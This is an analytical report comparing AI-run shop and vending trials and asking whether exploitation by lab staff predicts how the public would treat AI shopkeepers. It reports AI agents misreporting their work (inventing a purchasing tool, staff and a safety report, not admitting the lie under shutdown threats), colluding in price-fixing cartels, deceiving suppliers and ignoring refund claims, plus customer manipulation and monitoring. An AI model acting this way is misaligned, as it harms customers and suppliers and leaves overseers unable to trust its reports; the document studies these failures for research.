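Demand later became the bigger problem. In its first weeks, the café had between 50 and 80 visitors a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). If the $5,700 came in over those two weeks, the café took in roughly $5 to $8 per visitor. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. At the earlier rate, that is less than $80 a day before paying for coffee, wages or rent. On many days, Mona's tokens alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

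### Did the public try to exploit the agents?

The clearest attempt to test Luna's limits came from Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident who already knew about Andon Market. He joked to Axios that he had been trying to "gaslight" the agent. Lee asked how it set its prices and tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie. Luna wouldn't reveal its margins, referred some questions to an "assistant", and didn't give him the deal he wanted.

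Luna had been listening to the conversation, and its touchscreen had displayed an enthusiastic note about the Axios reporter being in the shop. A customer bargaining without a reporter present might have done better than Lee, although nothing in the account suggests that Luna became stricter because of the reporter.

In Stockholm, two customers negotiated successfully, but neither seems to have tricked Mona. One wanted to give away free coffee and paid $952 for 300 codes that people could exchange for a cup. That works out at:

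$952 ÷ 300 ≈ $3.17 a cup

Whether this was a good deal for the café depends on its normal prices and on how many people used their codes. An unused code would be pure profit. The other customer, a startup, paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months, which cost the café almost nothing. The two deals were worth $1,269, a large sum for a café that took in a little over $4,000 in its first two weeks. Negotiation probably helped the business here, since a café with fixed prices and no one to bargain with would have missed both sales.

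Press reports are a poor way to count attempts to fool the agents, however, because reporters stay for about an hour and can't see the agents' other conversations. Andon Labs has said how often people tried this with its office machines, but it hasn't released a similar count for its public shops.

There may be fewer attempts to fool the agent in public because there are fewer customers. If the two visitors an hour that IEEE Spectrum saw were typical, Andon Market would get about 18 people in a nine-hour day. If one in 20 tried to fool Luna, that would be roughly one attempt a day. At the same rate, there would be nine attempts a day in an office with 180 daily messages.

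The usual tricks are also harder to pull off by phone than from a desk, where people can work on them between other tasks. Long needed hours to win over Claudius, and few people would stay on the phone that long in a shop with a clerk listening. A caller can't easily send a forged PDF or see what worked for the previous customer.

### The trials side by side

| | Anthropic office, first phase | Wall Street Journal newsroom | Andon Market | Stockholm café |
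|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anthropic employees | Nearly 70 journalists | The public | The public |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6; Fable 5.2 by December 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 |
| Interface | Slack and self-checkout | Slack and a touchscreen | Phone and iPad, with clerks nearby | Baristas, or a phone to the agent |
| Who knew an AI was in charge | Practically everyone | Everyone in the Slack channel | Some before they came, others once inside | Many before they came; a screen informed the rest |
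| Main losses | About $200 in a month | Over $1,000 at one point, before returning the PlayStation | About $40,000 off the balance in five months | Over $16,000 off the balance in the first weeks, including set-up |
| Main failures | Discounts, giveaways and sales below cost | Free stock, odd purchases and belief in forged papers | Unappealing stock, few buyers and forgotten staff rules | Bad stock orders, then few buyers |

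The customers who haggled by chat cost the shops money through concessions such as discounts, free goods and a PlayStation. The public shops gave little away, as far as anyone knows, but they sold very little while paying for premises, staff, stock and tokens.

If Lee had talked Luna into selling the hoodie at half price, the shop would have given up $37.50, and it would have taken more than 1,000 such deals to use up $40,000. A shop with two visitors an hour, most of whom don't buy anything, could refuse every discount and still run out of money. The newsroom, by contrast, had keen customers and hardly any fixed costs, so one bad pricing decision was enough to ruin the business.

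A large loss does not show that an agent was easy to exploit. Andon Market's balance fell by an average of about $1,800 a week, more than the newsroom is known to have lost in its first week, though nobody is known to have tricked Luna.

### Why the comparison proves little

These trials are weak evidence that the public is more honest or less inventive than people in AI labs and newsrooms, because almost everything else changed along with the customers. Luna began on a model released after the ones that failed in the newsroom, so Lee may have dealt with a tougher shopkeeper. Long might have failed too if Luna had been on the newsroom's Slack, and Claudius running on Sonnet 3.7 might have sold Lee the hoodie for $1.

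The costs aren't comparable either. The machine at Anthropic stood in space the company provided. If its rent had been even a tenth of Andon Market's, it would have lost about $950 in the first month instead of $200, with the same customers and mistakes. The café's balance also includes startup costs, most of which don't apply to an office fridge.

Andon Labs could remove one of these differences fairly easily by letting Andon Market's customers text Luna for a month while keeping the model, stock and prices the same. If concessions rose sharply, speaking by phone had probably been limiting them. Some regulars from the technology industry might take the change as an invitation to seek concessions, but that would also be useful to know.

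The visitors weren't a normal sample of the public. Some of the people Axios met at Andon Market had made a special trip to see the AI, while others learned of it only as they walked in. The shop's website advertises "San Francisco’s first AI-owned boutique" and links to its press coverage. In Stockholm, Business Today (2026) reported that the café was becoming a tourist attraction, even though its sign was so easy to miss that one visitor walked past the entrance twice. Mona told Nextgov/FCW that people came for the novelty of an AI-run café.

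## Which failures did the customers not cause?

Some of the office agents' strangest failures happened when nobody was trying to trick them. We can separate these from the failures that staff provoked by asking whether the same thing would have happened with a polite buyer who wanted a snack.

| What set off the failure | Examples | Would it happen with a polite buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pushed for it | The $5 MacBooks, the rigged election, the forged board papers | No |
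| A customer made a sincere request | Guessed prices, the invented Venmo account, the "nuclear payment" messages | Yes |
| No customer was involved | The invented colleague "Sarah", the agents' overnight chats | Yes |

The table sorts causes, and one episode can have several. An employee's joke created the demand for tungsten cubes, for example, but Claudius lost money on them because it guessed the price. It could have made the same mistake with a sincere order for Japanese cider.

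### Guessed prices and an invented account

Anthropic called the false Venmo account from the first phase a hallucination, meaning the model made it up and presented it as fact. A language model can write a plausible account name as easily as a correct one, and a buyer has no way to tell them apart. Cooperative customers would only have made things worse, because they would have tried to pay as instructed.

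Anthropic didn't say how many people received the false details or whether anyone sent money to the wrong account. The payment links in the second phase probably made this error much less likely, because a tool created each link and Claudius no longer had to generate the account details itself.

Customers didn't cause the losses from guessed prices either, because a quote below cost loses money even when the buyer is polite and pays it. In the second phase, with price checks in place, Anthropic found Claudius much better at "good-faith business interactions", meaning that it reliably found products, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. More adversarial staff could still exploit its eagerness to please, so the improvements helped most with customers who weren't causing trouble.

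### Two days as a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

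The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. After Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled staff, it stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

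Anthropic couldn't say what triggered the episode or why it ended, but noted that parts of the setup were deceptive, since Claudius was told it was using email when its messages went through Slack. Another possible cause is that Claudius's instructions made it the owner of a business with a home office, and nearly every such owner in a model's training text is a person who can visit a supplier and sign a contract. However, the same instructions called it "a digital agent", so it had been given the correct information about what it was.

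People played a part, but they didn't push Claudius into the claim. The employee from Andon Labs corrected an error, and the customers asked reasonable questions about the blazer. A buyer who only wanted a snack that morning might have waited for a delivery that was impossible. The customers' scepticism may even have helped, although Claudius replaced one made-up story with another, and its April Fool's Day excuse would not have been available on most other days.

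This was one episode in about a month of trading, with one model, so it gives little evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that a shopkeeping agent can go badly wrong without a hostile customer.

### What the agents wrote to each other

Claudius reported to Seymour Cash in a Slack channel set up for the two agents. Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night, drifting from business into "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour celebrated that the business had gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replied with a list of "ultimate completion metrics", including 27 notes documenting the journey.

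No customer took part in these chats between the two agents. Anthropic compared them with the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a similar drift it had described when it released Claude 4. Both agents ran on the same model, so each was likely to continue the other's style. More aggressive prompting eventually stopped the habit.

Andon Labs saw the same escalation in its own network. Its agents wrote longer, less professional messages to one another than to customers, so the customers' presence may have calmed them. In one case, a customer made an ordinary suggestion to sell gym membership cards, and the agents exaggerated its potential. An operations agent promised a proposal within two hours and predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk". The chief executive agent called this an "empire transformation".

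The "nuclear payment" messages also began with an ordinary problem, delayed refunds. A chief executive agent noted that task 442 was blocked, then repeatedly described this as the "annihilation" of its "nuclear payment authority" and the destruction of its empire's foundation.

A polite buyer can want a refund too, so this failure could have happened without playful staff. The staff may still have contributed by ordering things that later needed refunding. The immediate problem was that the agent had a task it couldn't complete and no sensible way to wait.

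Andon Labs found no model taking action as drastic as its language, but in extreme cases an agent's growing urgency kept it from using its tools efficiently. The company also worried that a person or another agent might take the drastic messages literally.

### The purchasing tool that didn't exist

The organisers themselves prompted another group of failures. In one exchange, Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon "in a headless mode", meaning through a web browser without a visible window. The agent had no such tool, but it described a script that logged in to Andon Labs' Amazon account, put a product in the cart and stopped just before the purchase.

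Backlund asked for details, and the agent gave more each time. It named the tool "amz_cart_stager" and listed its inputs, including quantity and delivery speed. When he suggested that the agent was lying, it answered that the script ran on a separate server and so didn't appear among its visible tools. He then threatened it with closer monitoring, a replacement model or a shutdown. The agent offered to "stop pre-staging" carts, but didn't admit that it had never prepared one, and asked for someone to click the button to order a $299 Apple Watch.

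A buyer who wanted a snack would not have asked for a script's inputs, so the agent told most of this elaborate story only because an organiser questioned it. But Backlund's opening question suggests that the agent had already said something about using Amazon, so the first false claim could have come up during a normal order.

Petersson got similar answers from an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. Speaking as a customer from outside the company, he asked who made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The agent described a pricing team of four and, when he asked for their names, invented four. Another time, he asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which didn't exist. The agent made up the findings and a link to the report, and said it had emailed him a copy, although its reasoning indicated that it couldn't send one.

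The founders asked leading questions, each time assuming that a team or a document existed, but ordinary customers often ask leading questions too. A customer who asks "Has my order shipped?" assumes that the shop has placed the order, and Andon Labs found that its agents sometimes gave false answers about special orders as well. The founders' questions made the inventions longer and funnier, but the same weakness would also affect ordinary customers.

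### A shop without playful customers

Vending-Bench, the simulation that came before the office shops, is a useful comparison because its customers can't talk. Backlund and Petersson gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charged it $2 a day. The agent found suppliers through web searches and ordered by email. A run could last 2,000 messages, but it ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

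The model that played the suppliers used information about real wholesalers, and the published design included no instruction to cheat. A formula simulated the customers. For each product, a model estimated a normal price, normal sales and how strongly buyers react to price changes. The program then adjusted sales for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and added some random variation.

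In its simplest form, the price part works like this. Suppose a drink normally sells for $2.00, eight people buy it each day, and every 1% increase in price cuts sales by 2%. If the agent charges $2.50, which is 25% more, it sells:

8 × (1 − 2 × 0.25) = 4 drinks a day

Nobody in this simulation can ask for a discount, invent a job title or order a metal cube for fun, but the agents still made serious mistakes. GPT-4o mini sold an average of 473 items, compared with 344 for the one person who tried the task, but it ended with $582 while the person ended with $844. Backlund and Petersson found that it had set its prices too low, so an agent can undercharge even when no customer asks for a discount.

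The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged $2,218 over five runs. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived before it had. When the machine couldn't be restocked, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and declared the business closed. The $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, and the agent reported this to the FBI's internet crime centre as an "automated cyber financial crime". The program kept prompting it to continue its mission. The agent replied that "the business is dead" and continued like this for hundreds of messages.

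The agent calculated that it had lost $24 to the supposed crime, or 12 days of fees. That matches the $476 left at the end of Sonnet's worst run. The meltdown itself cost almost nothing, but the agent lost the money it could have made if it had kept selling.

Other models reacted differently to the same kind of mix-up. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. A run of Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, then recovered with the help of fiction, much as Claudius did on 1 April. It began to write about itself as a character in a story, and after the character noticed the date on an email, the agent found its stock and made some sales.

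The simulation's resemblance to the office shop is strong evidence that false beliefs, escalating messages and appeals to the authorities can occur without jokes from staff. It is weaker evidence of how often these problems would occur in a real shop, partly because of how the simulation kept time. Suppliers gave an expected delivery date, and agents tried to restock that morning even though the goods might not arrive until later in the day. Many derailed runs began with this misunderstanding. In the real office, someone from Andon Labs carried the boxes and could tell the agent that they hadn't arrived yet.

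The samples are also small, with five runs for each model and one person who played for five hours, so one very bad or very good run changes the average a lot.

Backlund and Petersson tested one popular explanation for such failures, that the agent's memory, or context window, fills up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. This gives some reason to doubt that full memory explains much of the trouble in the newsroom, although the test simulated customers with a formula for snack sales, which is very different from a reporter's 140 messages.

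### Dishonest suppliers

Vending-Bench 2 is a harsher version of the simulation that lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's guide to the benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. In a related version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email one another.

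Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,017.59 in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. That was about 13% of the human estimate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for a later model, Claude Opus 5, but it's unclear whether those runs included competitors.

Resistance to fraud did not improve steadily as scores rose. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent dishonest wholesalers about thirty times as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It was also worse at bargaining, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

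Anthropic's training choices probably explain part of this. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reported that the company dropped a part of Opus 4.7's training that taught business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, after finding that it contributed to misbehaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the model's documentation, argues that a model without this training will be easier to scam.

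Opus 4.8 was easier to cheat than Opus 4.7, but apart from some price-fixing, Andon Labs found none of the lying and power-seeking it had seen in the earlier model.

The training change can't be the only cause, because Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs reduced how much the model reasoned before acting. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning, and the program had to compress the agent's history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspected that the agent lost useful information each time.

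The later simulations also produced misconduct that no customer had encouraged. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also told a supplier about a cheaper rival that didn't exist.

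A final bank balance doesn't show whether an agent lost money to a scam, a bad price or an empty machine. Other groups have since built simulated supermarkets and online stores, and *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents across several vending sites, notes that some of these tests trace gains and losses to particular actions. With a similar breakdown of the office shops' accounts, researchers could put a dollar figure beside each row of the table above.

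### Do newer models resist customers better?

There is some evidence that newer models are harder to deceive when the requests are dangerous. Anthropic's testers, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, found that in long conversations about violent extremism, Opus 4.8 recognised where the exchange was heading sooner than Opus 4.7 did and was less likely to accept an innocent explanation at face value. A customer who builds up a false story over many messages relies on the same kind of trust, but a model that is alert to extremism may still believe a customer's sad story about a small purchase.

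Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Opus 4.8 was worse at this than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports large gains. Better resistance might not have protected the newsroom's shop, because the forged board minutes contained false claims about who was in charge, and a model that refuses hidden instructions can still treat a fake document as genuine.

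Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8, but it made up factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently while unsure. A newer model could therefore still send a polite customer to the wrong payment account.

In the later simulations, refund demands are the closest thing to customer pressure. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 refunded a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. Each run lasts a simulated year, so the averages are about $1.42 and $109 a year. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty.

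Seymour Cash had tripled refunds in a real office in 2025, so Opus 5's low refunds look like the opposite fault. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark rewards only money and Opus 5's customers were simulated. Low refunds also don't show good judgement. If 100 customers ask for refunds and 80 of them have a fair claim, an agent that ignores everyone stops 20 cheats but wrongs 80 honest buyers. A tester would have to mix honest and dishonest claims, then count both wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals, to find out whether a newer model resists pressure better.

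## Can results from a lab's staff be carried over to other customers?

The office trials are a better guide to what can go wrong with an AI shopkeeper than to how much money another shop would lose. A weakness that an employee finds would still be there with other customers, but the losses it causes would depend on who those customers are and what they want.

The question became more practical in September 2026, when Andon Labs released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list. According to Slashdot, the platform lets people hand a business over to AI agents with access to email, phone and banking. Most businesses that use it will presumably sell to people with no connection to an AI lab.

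### The dispute over realism

The case for Andon Labs' decision to trade some realism for free safety testing is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a trick works in 5% of attempts. A shop needs about 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

An office where staff try to trick the agent three times a day would reach 59 attempts in about 20 days. Tuutti reported that the Stockholm café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days in November. If one in a hundred of its buyers tried to trick the agent, 59 attempts would take at least 590 days.

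Keen testers are very useful for finding weaknesses. But Andon Labs also concluded from the same machines that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves. An agent that fails only when people attack it several times a day might be ready for a shop where attacks are rare. Andon Labs also had other reasons for its conclusion, though, including the agents' poor long-term planning, which would cause trouble with any customers.

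Petersson thought the simulation would be a better guide than the lab trials to how a vending machine would do if nobody knew a language model was running it. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the founders for The Cognitive Revolution, thought that sounded right. It probably is right for that kind of machine, because people would buy a drink or walk past, which is roughly what the simulation's demand formula represents.

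But Andon Labs hasn't opened a shop like that. Its office agents take requests on Slack, and buyers at Andon Market have to phone Luna to pay. Sources reported that the call isn't technically necessary and that Andon Labs requires it so that people experience buying from an AI. Simulated customers can do little more than buy things and, in the later version, demand refunds, so they are a poor guide to a shop where everyone talks to the agent.

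The simulation is better at showing how an agent treats other businesses. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each model, plus four in which they competed. None of the models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Office customers would rarely see an agent's dealings with suppliers, and in the first shop at Anthropic the wholesaler was really Andon Labs. The suppliers in the simulation aren't real either, but playful staff didn't cause the deception there.

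Backlund predicted that people will try to fool any language model they can chat with. The newsroom trial fits that prediction, and so does an early report from Andon Market, where a clerk told Sources that customers most consistently bartered with Luna and asked for discounts.

This was one clerk's impression in the shop's first weeks, when some visitors had come specially to see the AI. The shop may also have encouraged haggling, because its goods had no price tags. Asking for a discount is very different from forging board minutes, but it was also the simplest way to cost the shop money at Anthropic. A public shop could have a higher rate of attempts to exploit the agent than a lab if every request for a discount counts, but a rate close to zero if only deception does. Backlund seems to be right about haggling, but there is hardly any evidence about how often the public would lie.

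By June 2026 the founders' views had moved closer together. Backlund told Latent Space that "Humans are just out of distribution", meaning that real people do things the simulated ones never did. Petersson added that the distribution of humans at Anthropic was very narrow. The two claims are compatible, since the office shops introduced behaviour that no formula had produced, but it came from a small and unusual group.

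Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, praised the journalists who had bankrupted Claudius. By Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, he saw everything that broke as something to fix. Testers can help find such faults even if they don't behave like ordinary shoppers. But a company with limited time needs to know how common each trick would be to decide what to fix first. Teaching an agent to check board minutes may save an ordinary shop nothing, while an agent that grants polite requests for discounts could lose it money every day.

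### A formula for losses

A shop's expected losses depend on several things that a trial can measure separately:

Expected loss per contact = attempt rate × success rate × average loss per success + loss per contact from honest mistakes

A contact is one conversation between a customer and the agent. Honest mistakes are errors, such as quoting a price below cost, that lose money without a customer tricking the agent. The numbers below are invented and don't include honest mistakes.

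| Customers | Attempt rate | Success rate | Average loss per success | Expected loss per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 20% | 10% | $30 | $0.60 |
| The public | 1% | 10% | $30 | $0.03 |
| The public, with determined fraudsters | 1% | 50% | $200 | $1.00 |

In the last row, one contact in a hundred comes from a determined fraudster and the other 99 customers try nothing.

If a company assumed that the public would cost it as much as its staff, its estimated loss would be 20 times the real loss in the second row. In the third row, the estimate would be only 60% of the real loss, even though far fewer people attack the agent. Fraudsters would cost as much as the staff if they made up just 0.6% of contacts.

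If the agent's honest mistakes also cost $0.20 per contact with any customer, the totals become $0.80, $0.23 and $1.20. Those mistakes then make up a quarter of the losses from staff, but 87% of the losses in the second row. The owner of that shop would learn more from the agent's ordinary pricing errors than from the most entertaining tricks.

Mistakes the agent makes on its own are also the failures most likely to carry over, since they don't depend on a customer's motives. Claudius made the same kind of false claim to both groups of customers. At Anthropic, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In the newsroom, Stern found a colleague looking for cash beside the machine because Claudius had said it left some there for her.

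The formula assumes a fixed attempt rate, but in practice the rate would change as attempts succeed. An employee who gets a free tungsten cube as a joke may then lose interest, as many of Anthropic's staff eventually did, while a fraudster who gets a cheap laptop has a reason to come back the next day with more accounts. Over a month, attempts could therefore fall in an office under conditions where they would rise in a public shop.

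A spending limit works on a different part of the formula. If the agent couldn't give away more than $50 at a time, the loss in the third row would fall to:

0.01 × 0.50 × $50 = $0.25

Human approval of purchases had a similar effect in the offices.

### The same agent can have different success rates

Even if Anthropic or Andon Labs had published a success rate for staff tricks, it would have described the agent and its customers together.

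Persistence alone could make a large difference. Suppose tricks of one or two messages work 5% of the time and, as Backlund recalled, long stories always work. If one attacker in ten persists, the overall success rate is:

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

If half of them persist, it is:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100% = 52.5%

The agent is as easy for an employee to fool as for a fraudster, but someone who hopes to gain $200 has a better reason to write ten more messages than someone who wants a bag of chips. The rate at which employees fool the agent could therefore be much too low an estimate for fraudsters.

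Technical skill could make a lab's staff either better or worse than other customers at manipulating the agent. AI researchers can spot gaps in the software that most people would miss. But they may also rely on famous jailbreaks, which developers have had time to train models against, so an experienced liar who has never heard of a jailbreak might do better than an engineer.

A single success proves that a trick can work on that agent, with that software and those rules. The $5 MacBooks showed that a name was weak proof of identity, even without a representative sample of shoppers. A failed attempt proves much less, especially when the request was an obvious joke.

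### Who was missing?

Professional fraudsters are the most important group that a staff trial leaves out. The staff wanted laughs, and they shared their best tricks in a channel that the organisers could read. A thief would keep a working trick quiet and use it on goods that are easy to resell. Thieves can also read about other people's tricks before choosing their own, so the shop would face the most effective trick rather than an average one.

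Children were also missing, unless an employee brought one to work. A child might ask for something repeatedly without meaning to cheat, and an agent that tends to agree to requests could give in. The greater danger is that it would sell a child something unsuitable. In the newsroom, Claudius offered to buy cigarettes for adult journalists. An agent that only reads messages can't see how old a customer is, and in an office it rarely needs to ask.

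A sale like that might earn the shop a profit while harming the customer, and the formula above would not count that harm. It would also not count the loss to an elderly person who pays too much because the agent sounded sure of its price. A trial with other customers would have to record their losses as well as the shop's.

Office trials also provide little evidence of how agents would handle angry customers. Staff sometimes had to wait for refunds, but probably few of them depended on the money, and they could find the organisers down the hall or on Slack. A stranger whose birthday present hasn't arrived may shout, threaten to dispute the card payment, or demand compensation. Agents that gave discounts to cheerful colleagues might give far more to somebody furious, or might get drawn into a long argument. Such a customer will often have a fair complaint, so an agent that simply refused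 more requests would not be an improvement.

The last missing group is people who don't know they are dealing with an AI. They would have no reason to try a jailbreak, but they might use ordinary tricks that work on human shopkeepers. They might also believe a delivery date the AI made up, which an AI researcher would have checked.

Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reported that most people who walked into the Stockholm café ordered, sat down and left without knowing about its AI manager. That could be true despite the screen that Nova News described, since customers may not have read it. But these customers could order from a barista, so their situation is close to Petersson's case of a machine that nobody knows is run by a model. Their behavior can't show how people would bargain with an AI that they took for a person.

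The closest recorded example involves a job applicant. The clerk at Andon Market told Sources that her phone interview with Luna went smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end of the call.

The law now limits trials that test how customers behave when they don't know they are dealing with an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious from the context. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, though a seller can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the bot. These rules seem to allow a vending machine whose stock and prices an AI chooses behind the scenes, but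 they would make it hard to run a trial in which the agent chats with customers and hides that it is an AI.

### Does working for the model's maker matter?

Customers with no tie to Anthropic exploited Claude in the newsroom trial, but another trial shows that customers with a tie don't always do so. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace that the company ran for one week in December 2025, where Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office.

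Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack. People couldn't step in or approve a deal, but they met afterwards to exchange the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants generally rated the deals as fair.

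The staff were still playful. One told Claude to negotiate like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Another told it to buy itself a present, and it picked 19 ping-pong balls. Someone else ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. But Anthropic reported nothing like the rigged election or the made-up discount codes.

Project Deal's setup probably explains much of the difference. People gave their agents instructions in advance, so nobody could wear an agent down over ten messages. Participants were also trading with colleagues, and one told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". An unfair price would have cost a colleague money, whereas a free cube from Claudius cost only the project.

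Anthropic noted that it hadn't made the market in Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial. It expected that companies trading through agents could have very different incentives, and named jailbreaks and hidden instructions as possible dangers. The fact that Project Deal went smoothly therefore doesn't show that such markets would be safe for strangers.

The tie to Anthropic may have mattered more for how people judged the service. When Anthropic asked participants whether they would pay for an agent like this, 46% said yes. The participants had volunteered, had each received $100, and were judging their employer's product. Anthropic described them as having "a possibly abnormal willingness to let AI play an influential role in their lives". A survey of people with no tie to Anthropic could easily produce a much lower figure.

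Other findings from the same people are more likely to carry over, because Anthropic used random assignment. It ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know the models differed, and they completed a survey before learning which version would decide the real exchanges.

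People completed about two more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, it sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer.

Loyalty to Anthropic can't explain the gap between the models, because all the participants worked there and were randomly assigned a model. The stronger model would probably have an advantage with other people too, although the dollar amount could change with the goods and the competition.

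The participants hardly noticed a difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that would often happen by chance.

Using an AI company's staff may even make this finding easier to carry over to other customers. If people who work at an AI company can't tell from their deals that a weaker model represented them, ordinary customers probably couldn't either. The survey was small and could have missed a modest preference for Opus, but there is no obvious reason why other customers would be better at spotting the difference.

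Project Deal also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This doesn't show that pressure fails on AI shopkeepers, because participants instructed their own agents before trading began, while Claudius's customers pressured the shop directly.

Neither project separates the effect of working for the model's maker from the effects of customers' other traits. One way to do so would be to open the same Claude-run shop at a software company that doesn't build AI models. Its engineers would have much of the same technical skill and could be just as playful, but they would have no stake in how Claude performed.

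### How to separate the customers from the agent

Anthropic's first shop and Andon Market differed in both model and customers, which is a problem when comparing them. This table illustrates the problem with invented losses per 100 contacts.

| | Lab staff | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $60 | $10 |
| Newer model | $20 | $3 |

Someone who sees only the older model's results with staff and the newer model's results with the public finds that losses fell from $60 to $3. They can't tell that changing only the customers would have cut losses by $50, or that changing only the model would have cut them by $40. To learn this, an organiser has to test both models with both groups, ideally in the same months and with the same stock, prices and tools.

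The model is the easier of the two to vary. Claudius already answered each Slack thread with a separate branch of the agent, so Andon Labs could randomly assign each customer to one of two models, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. Both models would use the same name, and each customer would stay with one model. Petersson told Latent Space that Andon Labs was planning to try different models in the same kind of physical shop. With one shop per model, a good location or a busy month could still determine which model did better. Petersson acknowledged that two public sites were probably too few to show which models make a profit.

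A trial with members of the public would need a log of every contact, including ordinary orders and failed tricks. The organisers would have to write down what counts as an attempt to trick the agent before the trial starts. For example, offering $2 for a $3 drink might be haggling, while inventing a discount code is clearly deception. Recording haggling and deception separately would settle much of the disagreement over how the public behaves.

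In 2025, Andon Labs used other language models to read the shop agents' messages in real time and flag clear problems, and later used a reasoning model to search the exported history for misbehaviour. The same models could label the customers' attempts. But the real-time monitors processed only a small window of messages, so they are likely to miss a false story that someone builds up slowly. To label the attempts, a model should read whole conversations, and people should check a sample of its labels.

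The organisers should also separate testers from buyers. Testers could have their own channel and play money, so that their orders wouldn't distort the sales figures. The main channel would be for people who wanted to buy something. Some testers would surely attack the main channel anyway, because fooling the real shop is more fun. The organisers would have to mark those contacts in the log instead of treating them as normal trade.

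Organisers could measure how much the experiment itself encourages attacks by randomly varying what customers are told. One sign might say only that an AI runs the shop. A second could add that the shop is an experiment, and a third could also invite people to look for weaknesses. All three disclose the AI, so they shouldn't conflict with disclosure laws. If attacks rose only with the third sign, the invitation would be the likely cause. If attacks were common under all three, Backlund's view would look much stronger.

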